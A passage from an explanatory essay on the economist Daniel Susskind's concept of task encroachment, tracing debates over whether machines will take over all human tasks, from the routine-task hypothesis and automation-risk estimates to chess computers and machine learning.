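# Task encroachment: how machines take over human work, and whether they will take over all of it

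## What task encroachment means and where the idea came from

Task encroachment is the economist Daniel Susskind's name for the way machines spread, one task at a time, into work that people used to do. A dermatologist, for example, examines marks on the skin and judges which may be cancer, explains the result to the patient, removes growths when necessary and checks on the patient later. In 2017 a group at Stanford University published a system that judges from a photograph whether a mark may be cancer. According to Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, it was as accurate as 21 leading dermatologists. The system did only this task, so dermatologists still had to do the rest.

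Susskind sees technological progress as this event repeated across the whole economy for decades. Machines take on tasks gradually, in an order nobody can predict, and no set of tasks is permanently beyond them. They often take over a task only in part. Diagnostic systems miss some illnesses, and several members of the Stanford team later warned that theirs may have learned, in part, to detect the rulers that appear in photographs of suspicious marks.

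### The claims inside the idea

The idea of task encroachment combines three claims: machines do more tasks over time, people cannot reliably predict the order in which this happens, and no boundary between machine tasks and human tasks is permanent. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another.

Susskind writes in the Handbook chapter that it is "very hard to say what machines might do in the future", but "relatively certain" that they will do more than they do today. In a lecture released as a podcast by Gresham College in London, he described technologies creeping into working life "falteringly, stutteringly, but fairly relentlessly".

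The claim about boundaries is stronger than the claim about direction and does not follow from it. Suppose machines could do 60 per cent of all tasks this year, 70 per cent next year, 75 the year after and 77.5 the year after that, with each gain half the size of the last. The share would rise every year but never reach 80 per cent. Susskind therefore needs a further argument about how machines work to rule out such a ceiling, and he gave one in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (Susskind, 2016). Economists had mostly assumed that machines could not take over tasks whose steps people cannot put into words. Susskind replied that a machine need not copy the human steps, and that "in the limit everything is routinisable at a cost". He calls a task routinisable if there is some procedure a machine can follow to do it. The thesis supports this with cases, such as driving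 and reading handwriting, in which machines came to do what economists had said they could not. Such cases can show that a particular boundary was wrong, but not that no other boundary exists.

None of the claims includes a timeline. They are consistent with machines taking ten years or two centuries to reach the last human task. The heads of the large technology companies now say that AI will outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years. In *A World Without Work*, an April lecture with the same title as his 2020 book, Susskind (2026) says that outcome is possible but not inevitable.

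Susskind also uses "take on" ambiguously. Sometimes he means that a machine has become able to do a task, and sometimes that employers actually use the machine in place of a person. A machine may be able to do a task long before employers use it. Susskind observes that some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but cost so much more than a human cleaner that it makes sense to employ the cleaner. A survey of what machines can do will therefore usually include more tasks than a survey of what they are doing.

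### From jobs to tasks

The thesis defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". A job consists of many tasks, and two people with the same job title may divide their time among them differently. Economists broadly group whatever performs the tasks into labour, meaning people's work, and capital, which here means machines and software.

For most of the twentieth century, economists thought about technology using a production function rather than tasks. A production function is a single equation relating the quantities of capital and labour to the economy's output. New technology entered as a multiplier, so if an invention doubled the productivity of labour, the economy behaved as though it had twice as many workers. Susskind has two objections to this approach. The first is that technology can only help the factor it affects, since nothing in the equation represents a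 machine displacing a person from an activity. The second is that the equation doesn't explain how technology helps, because workers simply become better at everything they do.

Later economists split labour into two kinds, and this produced the theory of skill-biased technical change, the standard account until about 2000. It began from a puzzle. After the Second World War the number of educated workers rose steeply in many countries, which ought to have lowered their pay relative to everyone else's, and yet their relative pay went up. The theory's answer was that new technologies, computers above all, needed skilled people to run them, so that demand for graduates outran even the growing supply. The usual version, which economists call the canonical model, gives the wage of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers as

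ln(wH/wL) = ((σ − 1)/σ) · ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) · ln(LH/LL)

where w stands for wages, A for productivity and L for the number of workers, H and L mark the high- and low-skilled groups, and σ measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other. Take σ to be 2, purely for illustration. If the number of graduates relative to non-graduates doubles, their relative wage falls by about 29 per cent. If technology also makes them four times as productive relative to non-graduates, that effect alone doubles the relative wage, and the two together raise it by about 41 per cent. Supply and price rise at once, and the puzzle goes away.

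But in this model, as Susskind points out, technological progress can lower one group's wage relative to the other's but never in absolute terms. Early in this century, the model stopped fitting the facts. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, another Gresham lecture, recalls that real wages were falling for large groups of workers, and that the most surprising changes were happening to middle-skilled workers, whom a theory of high and low skill barely covered.

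David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane raised a different objection in 2003, which was that skill-biased change named the link between computers and educated workers but didn't explain what computers did to create it. They added tasks as a step between workers and products. Susskind's thesis gives a general form of this approach, in which one set of equations describes how well each kind of worker or machine performs each task, and another describes how tasks combine into goods. For example, one unit of low-skilled labour might produce five units of nail-hammering but only two of equation-solving. Economists can then model a machine that improves at hammering but not at equation-solving, and ask what happens to the people who used to hammer.

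Autor (2022) gives his own history of these changes of mind in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*. He counts four schools of thought in four decades, and his subtitle runs from "Unbridled Enthusiasm" through "Qualified Optimism" to "Vast Uncertainty". Susskind describes a move from "blinkered optimism" to "creeping pessimism". Both economists describe a profession that has grown less confident, and their agreement is more convincing because they disagree about a good deal else.

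### The substituting and complementing forces

In a model that includes tasks, technology can affect the demand for human work in two opposite ways. The substituting force displaces people from tasks that machines take over. The complementing force raises demand for people in the tasks they still do. Whether a technology increases or reduces total demand for human work depends on which force is larger.

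Substitution is easy to see because somebody loses a piece of work to a visible machine. The complementing force is less direct, and Susskind distinguishes several ways it operates. Technology can make people better at the tasks they keep. Riley's *A World Without Work (Daniel Susskind)* (2020), a report of a talk Susskind gave in Oxford, gives the example of architects using computer-aided design. Technology can also make the whole economy richer, so that people buy more of everything, including things that take human work to produce. And it can change what an economy produces. British agriculture employed 3.2 million people in 1860 and employs about 380,000 now, but the decline did not leave millions out of work, because other industries grew and hired.

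The two forces are roughly visible in data. *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (Autor and Salomons, 2017) covers 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. When an industry's productivity rose, employment in that industry tended to fall, but employment elsewhere rose enough to make up for the loss. The net effect on the share of people in work was slightly positive. The data end in 2007 and reflect productivity growth from every cause, not only machines taking over tasks. Still, the findings fit Susskind's view that earlier generations wrongly expected mass unemployment because they focused on the substituting force and overlooked or underrated the other.

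He does not conclude that the pattern will last. Each route by which technology helps workers depends on people remaining the cheaper way to get the task done. Someone who makes candles by hand today may be far more productive than a candle-maker of two centuries ago, but this makes almost no difference to employment because machines make the candles. Extra income raises demand for goods, and so for the tasks needed to produce them, but machines may do those tasks. Encroachment therefore widens the range of tasks where machines replace people and, other things equal, narrows the range where machines make people more valuable. Whether the harm to workers must eventually outweigh the help depends on whether new human tasks appear as old ones go.

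Research papers use other names for these ideas. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the substituting force the "displacement effect" and split the complementing force into two effects in one paper and four in another. They also use "automation" narrowly, to mean growth in the set of tasks that capital can produce, which Susskind says is what he calls task encroachment.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

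Being better at a task does not always mean being the right one to do it. Susskind illustrates this with the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi, the best player in the world, were also the world's fastest knitter. He would have an absolute advantage in both activities, meaning that he would be more productive at each than anybody else. He still should not knit for a living, because every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's enormous income, while an ordinary knitter gives up very little. The ordinary knitter has the comparative advantage in knitting, meaning that he or she sacrifices less of other output to do it.

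The same arithmetic applies to a machine and a person. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal, it could write two reports, while the person could write only half of one. If people want both reports and meals, and machine time is scarce, total output is higher when the machine writes and the person cooks.

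So people can keep doing a task after a machine becomes better at it, and human work does not have to disappear even when machines are better at everything. But comparative advantage alone does not determine how much that work pays. A person who cooks two meals an hour beside a machine that could cook ten may earn a comfortable wage or a very low one.

### Where the phrase came from

Susskind described task encroachment before he named it. In the introduction to his 2016 thesis, he wrote of machines that "force labour to specialise in a shrinking set of tasks", but neither the introduction nor the abstract contains the phrase "task encroachment". His term at that stage was "increasingly capable machines", which he had first used in a 2015 book about the professions, written with his father, Richard Susskind.

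In February 2017 he published the argument as Oxford discussion paper number 819. A 2017 blog post, *technological unemployment will be worse than you think*, quotes the opening of the paper's abstract, which argues against the assumption that machines must follow human reasoning and does not mention encroachment. The same is true of the opening lines of a May version, which a Brazilian website quoted under the heading *Technological Unemployment (Susskind)*.

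The phrase appears in slides that Autor and Salomons presented on 27 June 2017 at the European Central Bank's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal. One slide lists kinds of economic model in which machines impoverish workers, and the entry for Susskind's reads "Task encroachment: No place left to hide". In the heading of the next slide, they judged that the evidence did not yet strongly support such models. Nine days later Susskind circulated a new draft, *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017), with "task encroachment" in the abstract. In the text, Susskind credits Autor and Salomons with both that expression and "no place left to hide". This suggests that they probably coined the phrase and he adopted it, although the body of his February or May version could have used it earlier. If they did coin it, the name came from a critic, since Autor was one of the three economists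 behind the view of machines that Susskind's paper set out to overturn.

The term reached a general audience in 2020 with Susskind's book *A World Without Work*. A hostile review in Open Letters Review quotes his statement that machines will "gradually, but relentlessly, advance further into the realm of tasks" that people perform, and objects to how much he has to assume to get from there to his conclusions. A draft of the Handbook chapter followed in September 2021. In later essays, Susskind follows the process to its end and asks what work would be left for people.

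The meaning of task encroachment has loosened since the July 2017 draft, where it is a process inside a mathematical model that ends with wages at zero. In *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, a Gresham lecture given in January 2026, Susskind recommends that economists start by assuming task encroachment, rather than from lists of what machines cannot do, and he leaves open how it will affect work. An economist can accept this later version and still expect wages to rise.

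## The case for a fixed boundary between human and machine tasks

Susskind set out to overturn a view of machines that comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the paper that brought tasks into the economics of technology. In it, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that a computer can do the parts of a job for which somebody can write down the rules. Economists call this the ALM hypothesis, after the authors' initials, and it became the usual starting point for research on automation. Most later attempts to distinguish human tasks from machine tasks either extend it or correct it.

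### The argument from rules

The argument starts from how computers work. Autor and colleagues compared them to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. One surviving program, for a silk portrait of Jacquard, runs to more than 10,000 cards. Computers are vastly faster than the loom, but in their account computers also carry out stored instructions that specify what to do in every situation that may come up.

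A programmer has to write the machine's instructions, and can include only steps that people are able to state. People can fully state the steps of many tasks, such as working out a payroll or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Autor and colleagues called such tasks routine, meaning only that the steps are explicit, not that the work is boring.

Many other tasks have steps that nobody can state. Autor and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace a driver's skill. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. Autor and colleagues called the tasks that depend on it non-routine, such as driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. If nobody can state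 the rules for a task, nobody can program a computer to follow them, and the task stays with people.

In *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox and added the examples of breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He also suggested why the obstacle affects some abilities and not others. People developed arithmetic and logic to solve formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start. Sight, balance and common sense evolved, so an engineer who wants to program them has to work backwards from abilities that people use without understanding how they work.

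The argument points to a lasting boundary because more computing power does not supply the missing rules. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. That makes payroll almost free to compute, but programmers still lack the rules for other tasks. In a 2004 book, which Susskind (2017) quotes in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Levy and Murnane gave the example of a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver takes in so much at once that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the turn.

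Autor and colleagues combined the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks with the more familiar one between mental and manual tasks. They expected computers to affect the four resulting groups differently.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace people | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make people more productive |
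| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: little effect either way |

### A weak and a strong reading

Susskind points out that economists have read the hypothesis in two ways. The weak reading is that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, and the strong reading is that they can do only routine tasks. He often finds both in the same paper, but the formal models mostly use the strong reading.

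The 2003 model shows how this happens. It describes the economy's output, Q, as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is human work on routine tasks, L_N is human work on non-routine tasks, C is computer capital and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much non-routine work matters. Computers and people are interchangeable inside the bracket, so pay for a unit of routine work can be no higher than the price of the computing that would replace it. Suppose β is 0.5 and that price halves. Pay for a unit of routine work halves too. Businesses then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine work, nearly all of it from machines if people move to better-paid tasks, and this abundance doubles the pay for a unit of non-routine work. Computers appear nowhere outside the bracket. However cheap they become, they never do any of the non-routine work.

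The authors were more cautious in their prose than in their formal model. They said that the model needs only the weak assumption that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. They wrote that city driving demands abilities that nobody could "at present" reduce to programmable rules, and that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns, and judged that these had so far played little part in the computer revolution. They had also taken advice from two computer scientists at MIT. As Susskind observes, their picture of computing closely matched the expert systems of the 1980s, a leading approach to AI in which programmers wrote down rules that human specialists had explained to them.

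They also acknowledged two ways round the obstacle. A machine need not do everything a person did. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, although they cannot check a signature or make polite conversation. An employer can also sometimes change the surroundings instead of the machine. A robot that could not find a windscreen in a cluttered garage can fit one on an assembly line, where it always arrives in the same place.

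A single machine that reliably does a task whose rules nobody can state is enough to refute the strong reading. The weak reading, which compares the two kinds of task, fails only if machines take on non-routine tasks as readily as routine ones. Autor and colleagues define a routine task as one that machines can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. If economists reclassify a task as routine whenever a machine masters it, no machine can count as evidence against either reading. The hypothesis is testable only if economists classify tasks in advance, as Autor and colleagues did with driving and handwriting.

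### The evidence from American jobs

Autor and colleagues tested the hypothesis using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook whose examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The researchers chose five scales to represent their kinds of task. They measured routine mental work, for example, by how far a job requires people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards. They matched the ratings to records of who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998, and expressed the results as percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average for every kind of task was 50.

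If computers replace people in routine tasks, the industries with the most routine work should have adopted them fastest once they became cheap, and on average they did. An industry whose routine share of work was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentage points higher in computer use by 1997. However, the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

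The mix of tasks changed as well. Between 1970 and 1998 the average score for routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and the score for routine manual work by 4.3. The score for analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and the score for directing and dealing with people rose by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s. The shifts were generally larger in industries where computer use grew faster. There was no significant relationship of this kind in the 1960s, before computers were common in workplaces, which makes it less likely that the industries that later bought computers were already changing for some other reason.

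Jobs also changed while keeping the same names. In 1976 a government careers guide described secretaries as people who mostly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. The 2000 edition described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The paper's main estimate, according to its abstract, is that the model can explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The calculations in the body of the paper support a narrower claim. For the whole period, the authors could measure only the movement of workers between occupations, and the task changes they linked to computers explain 20 to 25 per cent of the shift on that basis. The figure reaches 60 per cent or more only for 1980 to 1998, when they also count changes within occupations. They describe the exercise as illustrative because it treats computers as an outside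 cause, when employers in fact choose computers and tasks together.

The government handbook was also a weak source of data. It covered service jobs thinly, and when the authors tried broader measures for each kind of task, the link between computers and the decline of routine mental work was significant only in the 1990s. Better German data from Alexandra Spitz, which they cite, gave similar results. Later research supports the broader idea that workers lose pay when machines take over their tasks. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. They found that when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to those of other groups.

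All this is good evidence for the weak reading, but it cannot show whether the strong one is true. Routine work would have declined first whether machines could never do non-routine tasks or would simply take them over later.

### The decline of middle-paid jobs

The hypothesis could also explain job polarisation, although it was not devised to do so. In many rich countries, jobs in the middle of the pay scale were shrinking as a share of employment while jobs at the top and bottom grew. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning named this pattern in a 2003 working paper. The theory of skill-biased technical change could not easily explain the pattern.

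The ALM hypothesis could explain why computers removed work from the middle of the pay scale. Bookkeepers, clerks and machine operators earned middling wages for work that followed explicit procedures, so computers could replace them. Higher-paid managers and professionals relied on judgement and persuasion, which were hard to program. Cleaners, waiters and care workers relied on eyesight, movement and ordinary conversation, which were also very hard to program, but their jobs paid little because nearly everyone has these abilities. Some of the people who lost middle-wage work moved into lower-paid service jobs.

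According to Autor's figures, sales, office, production and operative jobs made up 60 per cent of American employment in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. In all 16 European Union countries in his figures, middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by 5 to 15 percentage points between 1993 and 2010. High-paid occupations gained share in all 16 and low-paid occupations in 14.

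So many countries changed in the same direction that a common cause seems likely, and cheap computing is a plausible one. Other possible causes Autor lists are import competition, the movement of work abroad, weaker unions and lower real minimum wages. He notes that computers made some of these changes easier, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. The American pattern itself is also disputed. Lawrence Mishel and two co-authors argued in 2013 that low-paid service jobs did not begin to grow until the 2000s, though Autor thinks their adjustments to the data produced an anomalous result.

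### Boundaries drawn by human ability

Ten years after the ALM paper, machines had begun to read handwriting and steer cars. In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) replaced the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks with a new one. They concluded that engineers could already automate almost any task, routine or not, if they had enough data on it. To find the exceptions, they used the engineering literature and a workshop at Oxford to identify three abilities that machines lacked, which they called engineering bottlenecks.

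Frey and Osborne identified three obstacles to automation. The first was perception and manipulation, which includes finding things in a cluttered room and handling objects of irregular shape. Robots could often do this once, but not reliably enough for a job that repeats a movement thousands of times a day with small variations. The second was creative intelligence, the ability to produce new and valuable ideas or objects. Frey and Osborne thought that a computer could easily produce something new, but that it was hard to state what people value clearly enough to program it. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. It requires recognizing emotions quickly and using common sense that people find hard to put into words.

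Frey and Osborne no longer treated tacit knowledge, the basis of Polanyi's paradox, as a general barrier to automation, but it remained a large part of their case that creative and social work would be hard to automate.

To measure the bottlenecks, they used O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by the skills and activities they involve. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they marked the 70 occupations they felt surest about, out of 702. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then used a statistical model of how the ratings related to the marks to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47 per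 cent of American employment, those below 0.3 for 33 per cent, and those in between for 19 per cent.

The 47 per cent figure estimates how much employment was in occupations that machines might become able to do over "perhaps a decade or two". It became famous as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many of those jobs would go. The figure also depends heavily on the 70 marks. When they trained the program on half of the marked occupations and tested it on the rest, it scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that their marks were consistent, but not that they were right, because the program was learning to reproduce them.

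Frey and Osborne based their boundary on what engineers could not yet automate, and they expected it to move. They forecast a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then slower progress while engineers worked on dexterity, and a second wave once machines gained creative and social intelligence. They put most managers, teachers, artists and scientists in the low-risk group, although they allowed that computers might fully replace scientists in the long run. The forecast would be wrong if machines did creative or social work at a professional's level before the early 2030s. Employers might also get around a bottleneck without more capable machines, as Kiva Systems did by sticking bar codes to warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location.

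In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming argued that social interaction is another case of tacit knowledge, because people read one another and react largely without conscious thought. He modelled a team whose members trade tasks according to comparative advantage, and in which social skill makes the trades easier. Using O\*NET ratings and employment records, he found that American jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs heavy in mathematics but light in social contact shrank by 3.3 points. In surveys of two generations of young Americans, social skills brought a larger gain in the labour market in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

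Deming's figures fit the idea that machines were bad at social tasks, but they would look much the same if employers had reorganised work around teams for unrelated reasons. They show the reward for social skill rising during decades when machines barely competed with people at it, so the real test comes when machines do compete. Deming's emphasis on social skill would survive in some form only if the extra pay for it held up once software could negotiate or coordinate as well as people.

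### Lines drawn since 2016

Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, proposed a rule of thumb in 2016. As Susskind reports it, AI can probably automate, now or in the future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. This nearly reverses the ALM hypothesis, because the tasks that Ng thought most exposed are largely tacit. People recognise a face in under a second, for example, because they do it without conscious steps. It is easy to misread the rule as implying that tasks that take a person an hour or a month are safe from automation. It does not imply this, so a machine that did a month's work would not contradict it. The rule would be in doubt if there were a quick judgement that machines never learned to make.

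Frey and Osborne reassessed their bottlenecks in 2023, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, after systems that generate text and images had reached the public. Oxford Martin School's announcement of the reappraisal, *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, quotes Frey as expecting the same bottlenecks to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". Part of the reasoning was that people cannot accept mistakes in the physical world and the new systems made many, so for the time being they would stay in lower-stakes work such as customer service.

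*Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, another article from the same institution, defines the boundary by comparative advantage. It argues that computers might eventually be able to do most tasks, but people would keep the comparative advantage in creativity, complex social interaction and unstructured environments. This claim is much harder to refute than one about what machines cannot do. It would still hold if a computer wrote better jokes than any comedian, provided that the computer's lead over people was even larger in other work. Refuting it would require evidence that machines had improved more relative to people in creative or social tasks than in others.

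In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu separated easy tasks from hard ones by how readily a machine can learn from results. Easy tasks have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, while hard tasks depend on context and have no objective outcome to learn from. He used the distinction to lower a forecast, and did not claim that machines could never do hard tasks. He estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 per cent once he allowed for hard tasks. Evidence that machines learn hard tasks as quickly as easy ones would refute the distinction, but a few impressive cases would not be enough, because his claim is about averages over a decade.

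Other researchers have kept to lists of human abilities. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Employment?* (Steele, 2024), a draft paper that covers 867 American jobs, adapts Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. Its barriers include theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and feel), flexible dexterity, and a combination of vision and strategy. Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT compiled a broader list called EPOCH: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope, with ethical judgement included under opinion and leadership under hope. They started from what people bring to work, whereas Frey and Osborne had looked at what engineers could not yet build.

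The evidence that could refute a list like this depends on what its words mean. If empathy means feeling something for a patient, a machine might comfort patients as well as any nurse and the list could still be right. If empathy means the effect on the patient, the list can be tested by measuring how well machines comfort patients. Only the effect matters for predicting who will do the work, unless patients care about the feeling itself.

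## The case that no such boundary will hold

The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks has already failed in its strong form, because machines now do some tasks whose rules nobody can state. Susskind's main example in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* is driving, and he adds two tasks that economists had more recently said machines could not do. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn wrote that machines could not readily take orders in restaurants. Later that year the American chains Chili's and Applebee's announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave recognising a bird from a glimpse as another example, and an app that identifies birds came out the same year.

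Economists disagree about why this happened. Autor, Levy and the law professor Dana Remus think that machines have begun to uncover rules that people follow without knowing it. Susskind thinks that the machines follow rules of their own. The disagreement matters for forecasts because human practice limits what machines can learn if they can only recover what people already do, but not if machines can find their own methods.

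### Hidden rules made explicit

Autor's explanation keeps the ALM hypothesis. A machine still needs rules, but a computer can infer them from examples of people doing the task, so a programmer no longer has to write them. On this account, a task that looked non-routine was routine all along, but people could not describe the routine.

Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, show how this could work for a judge who rules on claims of legal malpractice. The judge may be unable to explain how she weighs the facts. A programmer can instead collect her past decisions and estimate an equation such as

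Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

where Y is 1 if she finds for the plaintiff and 0 if she does not, each X records a feature of the case, each β is the weight that best fits her past decisions, and ε is whatever the features leave unexplained. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missed filing deadline gets a weight of 0.6 and a careless client a weight of −0.2. A careless client whose lawyer missed a deadline would score 0.4, which a reader could take as roughly a 40 per cent chance of winning.

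Remus and Levy conclude that if the equation fits, the judge has been following a mental procedure that gives the same result whenever the facts are the same. Her work was then routine, even if it never felt that way, and the equation expresses her tacit procedure mathematically.

Remus and Levy see limits to this. The task "must actually be routine", so no equation will do well at predicting a judge who decides identical cases differently. The equation is also reliable only for cases similar to the ones used to build it. If every past plaintiff was a woman, it may go wrong when the plaintiff is a man. In 2017, they also thought some legal tasks were too complex for any set of instructions. Their main example was unscripted conversation, in which a lawyer must answer unexpected remarks and work out why the other person is making them.

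### Rules of the machine's own

Susskind finds the mistake in a premise that Autor added after 2003. According to the original paper, a machine needs explicit rules. In 2014 Autor wrote that a programmer must also understand the steps a person takes, and then write a program that makes the machine "precisely simulate these steps". The argument needs this premise to get from people's tacit knowledge to a limit on machines. Susskind accepts that machines follow rules and that people often cannot state their own, but he denies that the machine's rules have to be the human ones. Many different sets of rules could get a task done, and people use only some of them, so others might work even if a programmer cannot extract the human rules.

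Autor had noticed that some machines work differently from people. He wrote in 2014 that Google's self-driving car steered by comparing its sensor readings with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, which made it "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a human driver. Susskind cites this as evidence for his own explanation.

The judge's equation could likewise match her decisions without matching her thinking. Remus and Levy treat the steps between the facts and the decision as a black box, so a good fit shows only that some rule connects the two. A child who adds up six sevens and a child who remembers the times table will both answer 42. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, describe a similar system that predicts US Supreme Court decisions as accurately as leading legal scholars, using 200 years of cases with up to 240 variables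 for each. They conclude that the system understands nothing about the law, whereas Remus and Levy would say that it had made the justices' tacit procedures explicit.

Both explanations predict accuracy, so accuracy cannot show which is right. Mistakes are more informative. The Stanford system for skin cancer may have learned, in part, to detect rulers in the images, and no dermatologist diagnoses cancer from the presence of a ruler, even tacitly.

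Autor pointed out to Susskind that engineers often cannot say what rules the newest machines follow. Susskind replies that this strengthens his case, because if nobody can check whether a machine's rules resemble a person's, the explanation has to allow for the possibility that they don't. That is a good reason to keep considering his explanation, but not evidence that the rules differ.

### How Deep Blue played chess

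Chess is the clearest case of a machine succeeding by a method no person could use. In the 1980s Richard Susskind helped build an expert system that told users whether a 1986 British law on hidden damage applied to them and when it was too late to sue. The builders could write the rules because Phillip Capper, the leading authority on that law, explained his reasoning. Susskind and Susskind recall that, by the same logic, a machine should never have been able to beat the best chess players, because a champion could offer a few tips but would attribute the rest to intuition and experience.

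At the time, the results supported them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. But in 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer.

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. It went through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those and so on, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards to find the move that led to the best position it could force, skipping lines of play that could no longer affect the choice. Slides from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, describe 30 linked computers, each with 16 chess chips, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Susskind and Susskind put its top speed at 330 million moves a second, and estimate that a great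 human player can explore about 100 moves in a turn.

The argument that cheaper computing cannot supply missing rules does not apply to chess, where programmers already had a usable rule. Kasparov writes that even in 2010 chess programs relied on search methods from the 1960s and 1970s. He narrowly beat Deep Blue in 1996, and IBM doubled the machine's processing power before the rematch. The same basic procedure that was hopeless against him in 1985 won once the computer could run it fast enough.

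Deep Blue still depended on human knowledge of chess. Its designers tried to score positions using every consideration that appeared in chess books, and Kasparov credits the programmers' "human wisdom" as well as the power of the machines. Deep Blue's search made up for knowledge that players had not managed to put into words.

Chess is also an unusually easy test for Susskind's argument. Both players can see the whole board, the rules are complete, and nobody disputes who won. Deep Blue's programmers wrote explicit instructions for all of its play, so by the 2003 definition its chess was a routine task. The match is strong evidence against Autor's later claim that a machine must simulate human steps. It does not show that machines can do tasks for which nobody can write instructions. For that, Susskind has to point to machines that learn.

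### The pragmatist revolution

Susskind calls the wider change the pragmatist revolution, and says that AI researchers before 1997 were mostly purists, who tried to build machines that copied human anatomy, human reasoning or the rules people followed. Pragmatists look for any method that works, and judge a machine by how well it does the task. The change was more gradual than that date implies, since chess programmers had been using search methods unlike human reasoning for decades, but the approach did beat a world champion in 1997.

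His later examples are machines that learn. Engineers got computers to recognise objects in photographs without first working out how human sight does it. They gave the computers millions of pictures that people had labelled, and the computers found statistical patterns that linked the pictures to the labels. A label such as "cat" gives only the answer, so the system has to learn how to reach it from the pixels. In the annual ImageNet contest, the winning system outperformed people for the first time in 2015, when it identified 96 per cent of images correctly. By 2017 the best system was at 98 per cent.

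Susskind and Susskind call the purist assumption the "AI Fallacy", and think that professionals commit it when they say that no machine could exercise judgement. They suggest asking what problem judgement solves, and answer that it is uncertainty. People consult a doctor or a lawyer when they don't know what to make of their situation, and Susskind and Susskind think that in many cases a machine could handle that uncertainty better than a person. Their argument works well for diagnosing a mark on the skin, because a biopsy can later show which diagnosis was right. It is weaker for a judge choosing a fair sentence, because no later test reveals the correct sentence, and people who disagree about it are often not uncertain about any fact.

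In an extract from his 2020 book, in Penguin's *Preparing for a world without work*, Susskind compares abilities to a range of mountains. People stand on one peak, which they reached by one route. Evolution tried only a few of the possible designs for a capable machine. Engineers are now trying others, and Susskind finds it hard to see how they could fail to find designs that go far beyond human ability. He concludes that scientists do not have to understand the brain before they can build machines that outperform it, and that human ability is not an upper limit. Chess programs support both conclusions, but they do not show that every ability can be achieved in a nonhuman way. Some may require something that works much as a person does.

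### What "routinisable" means

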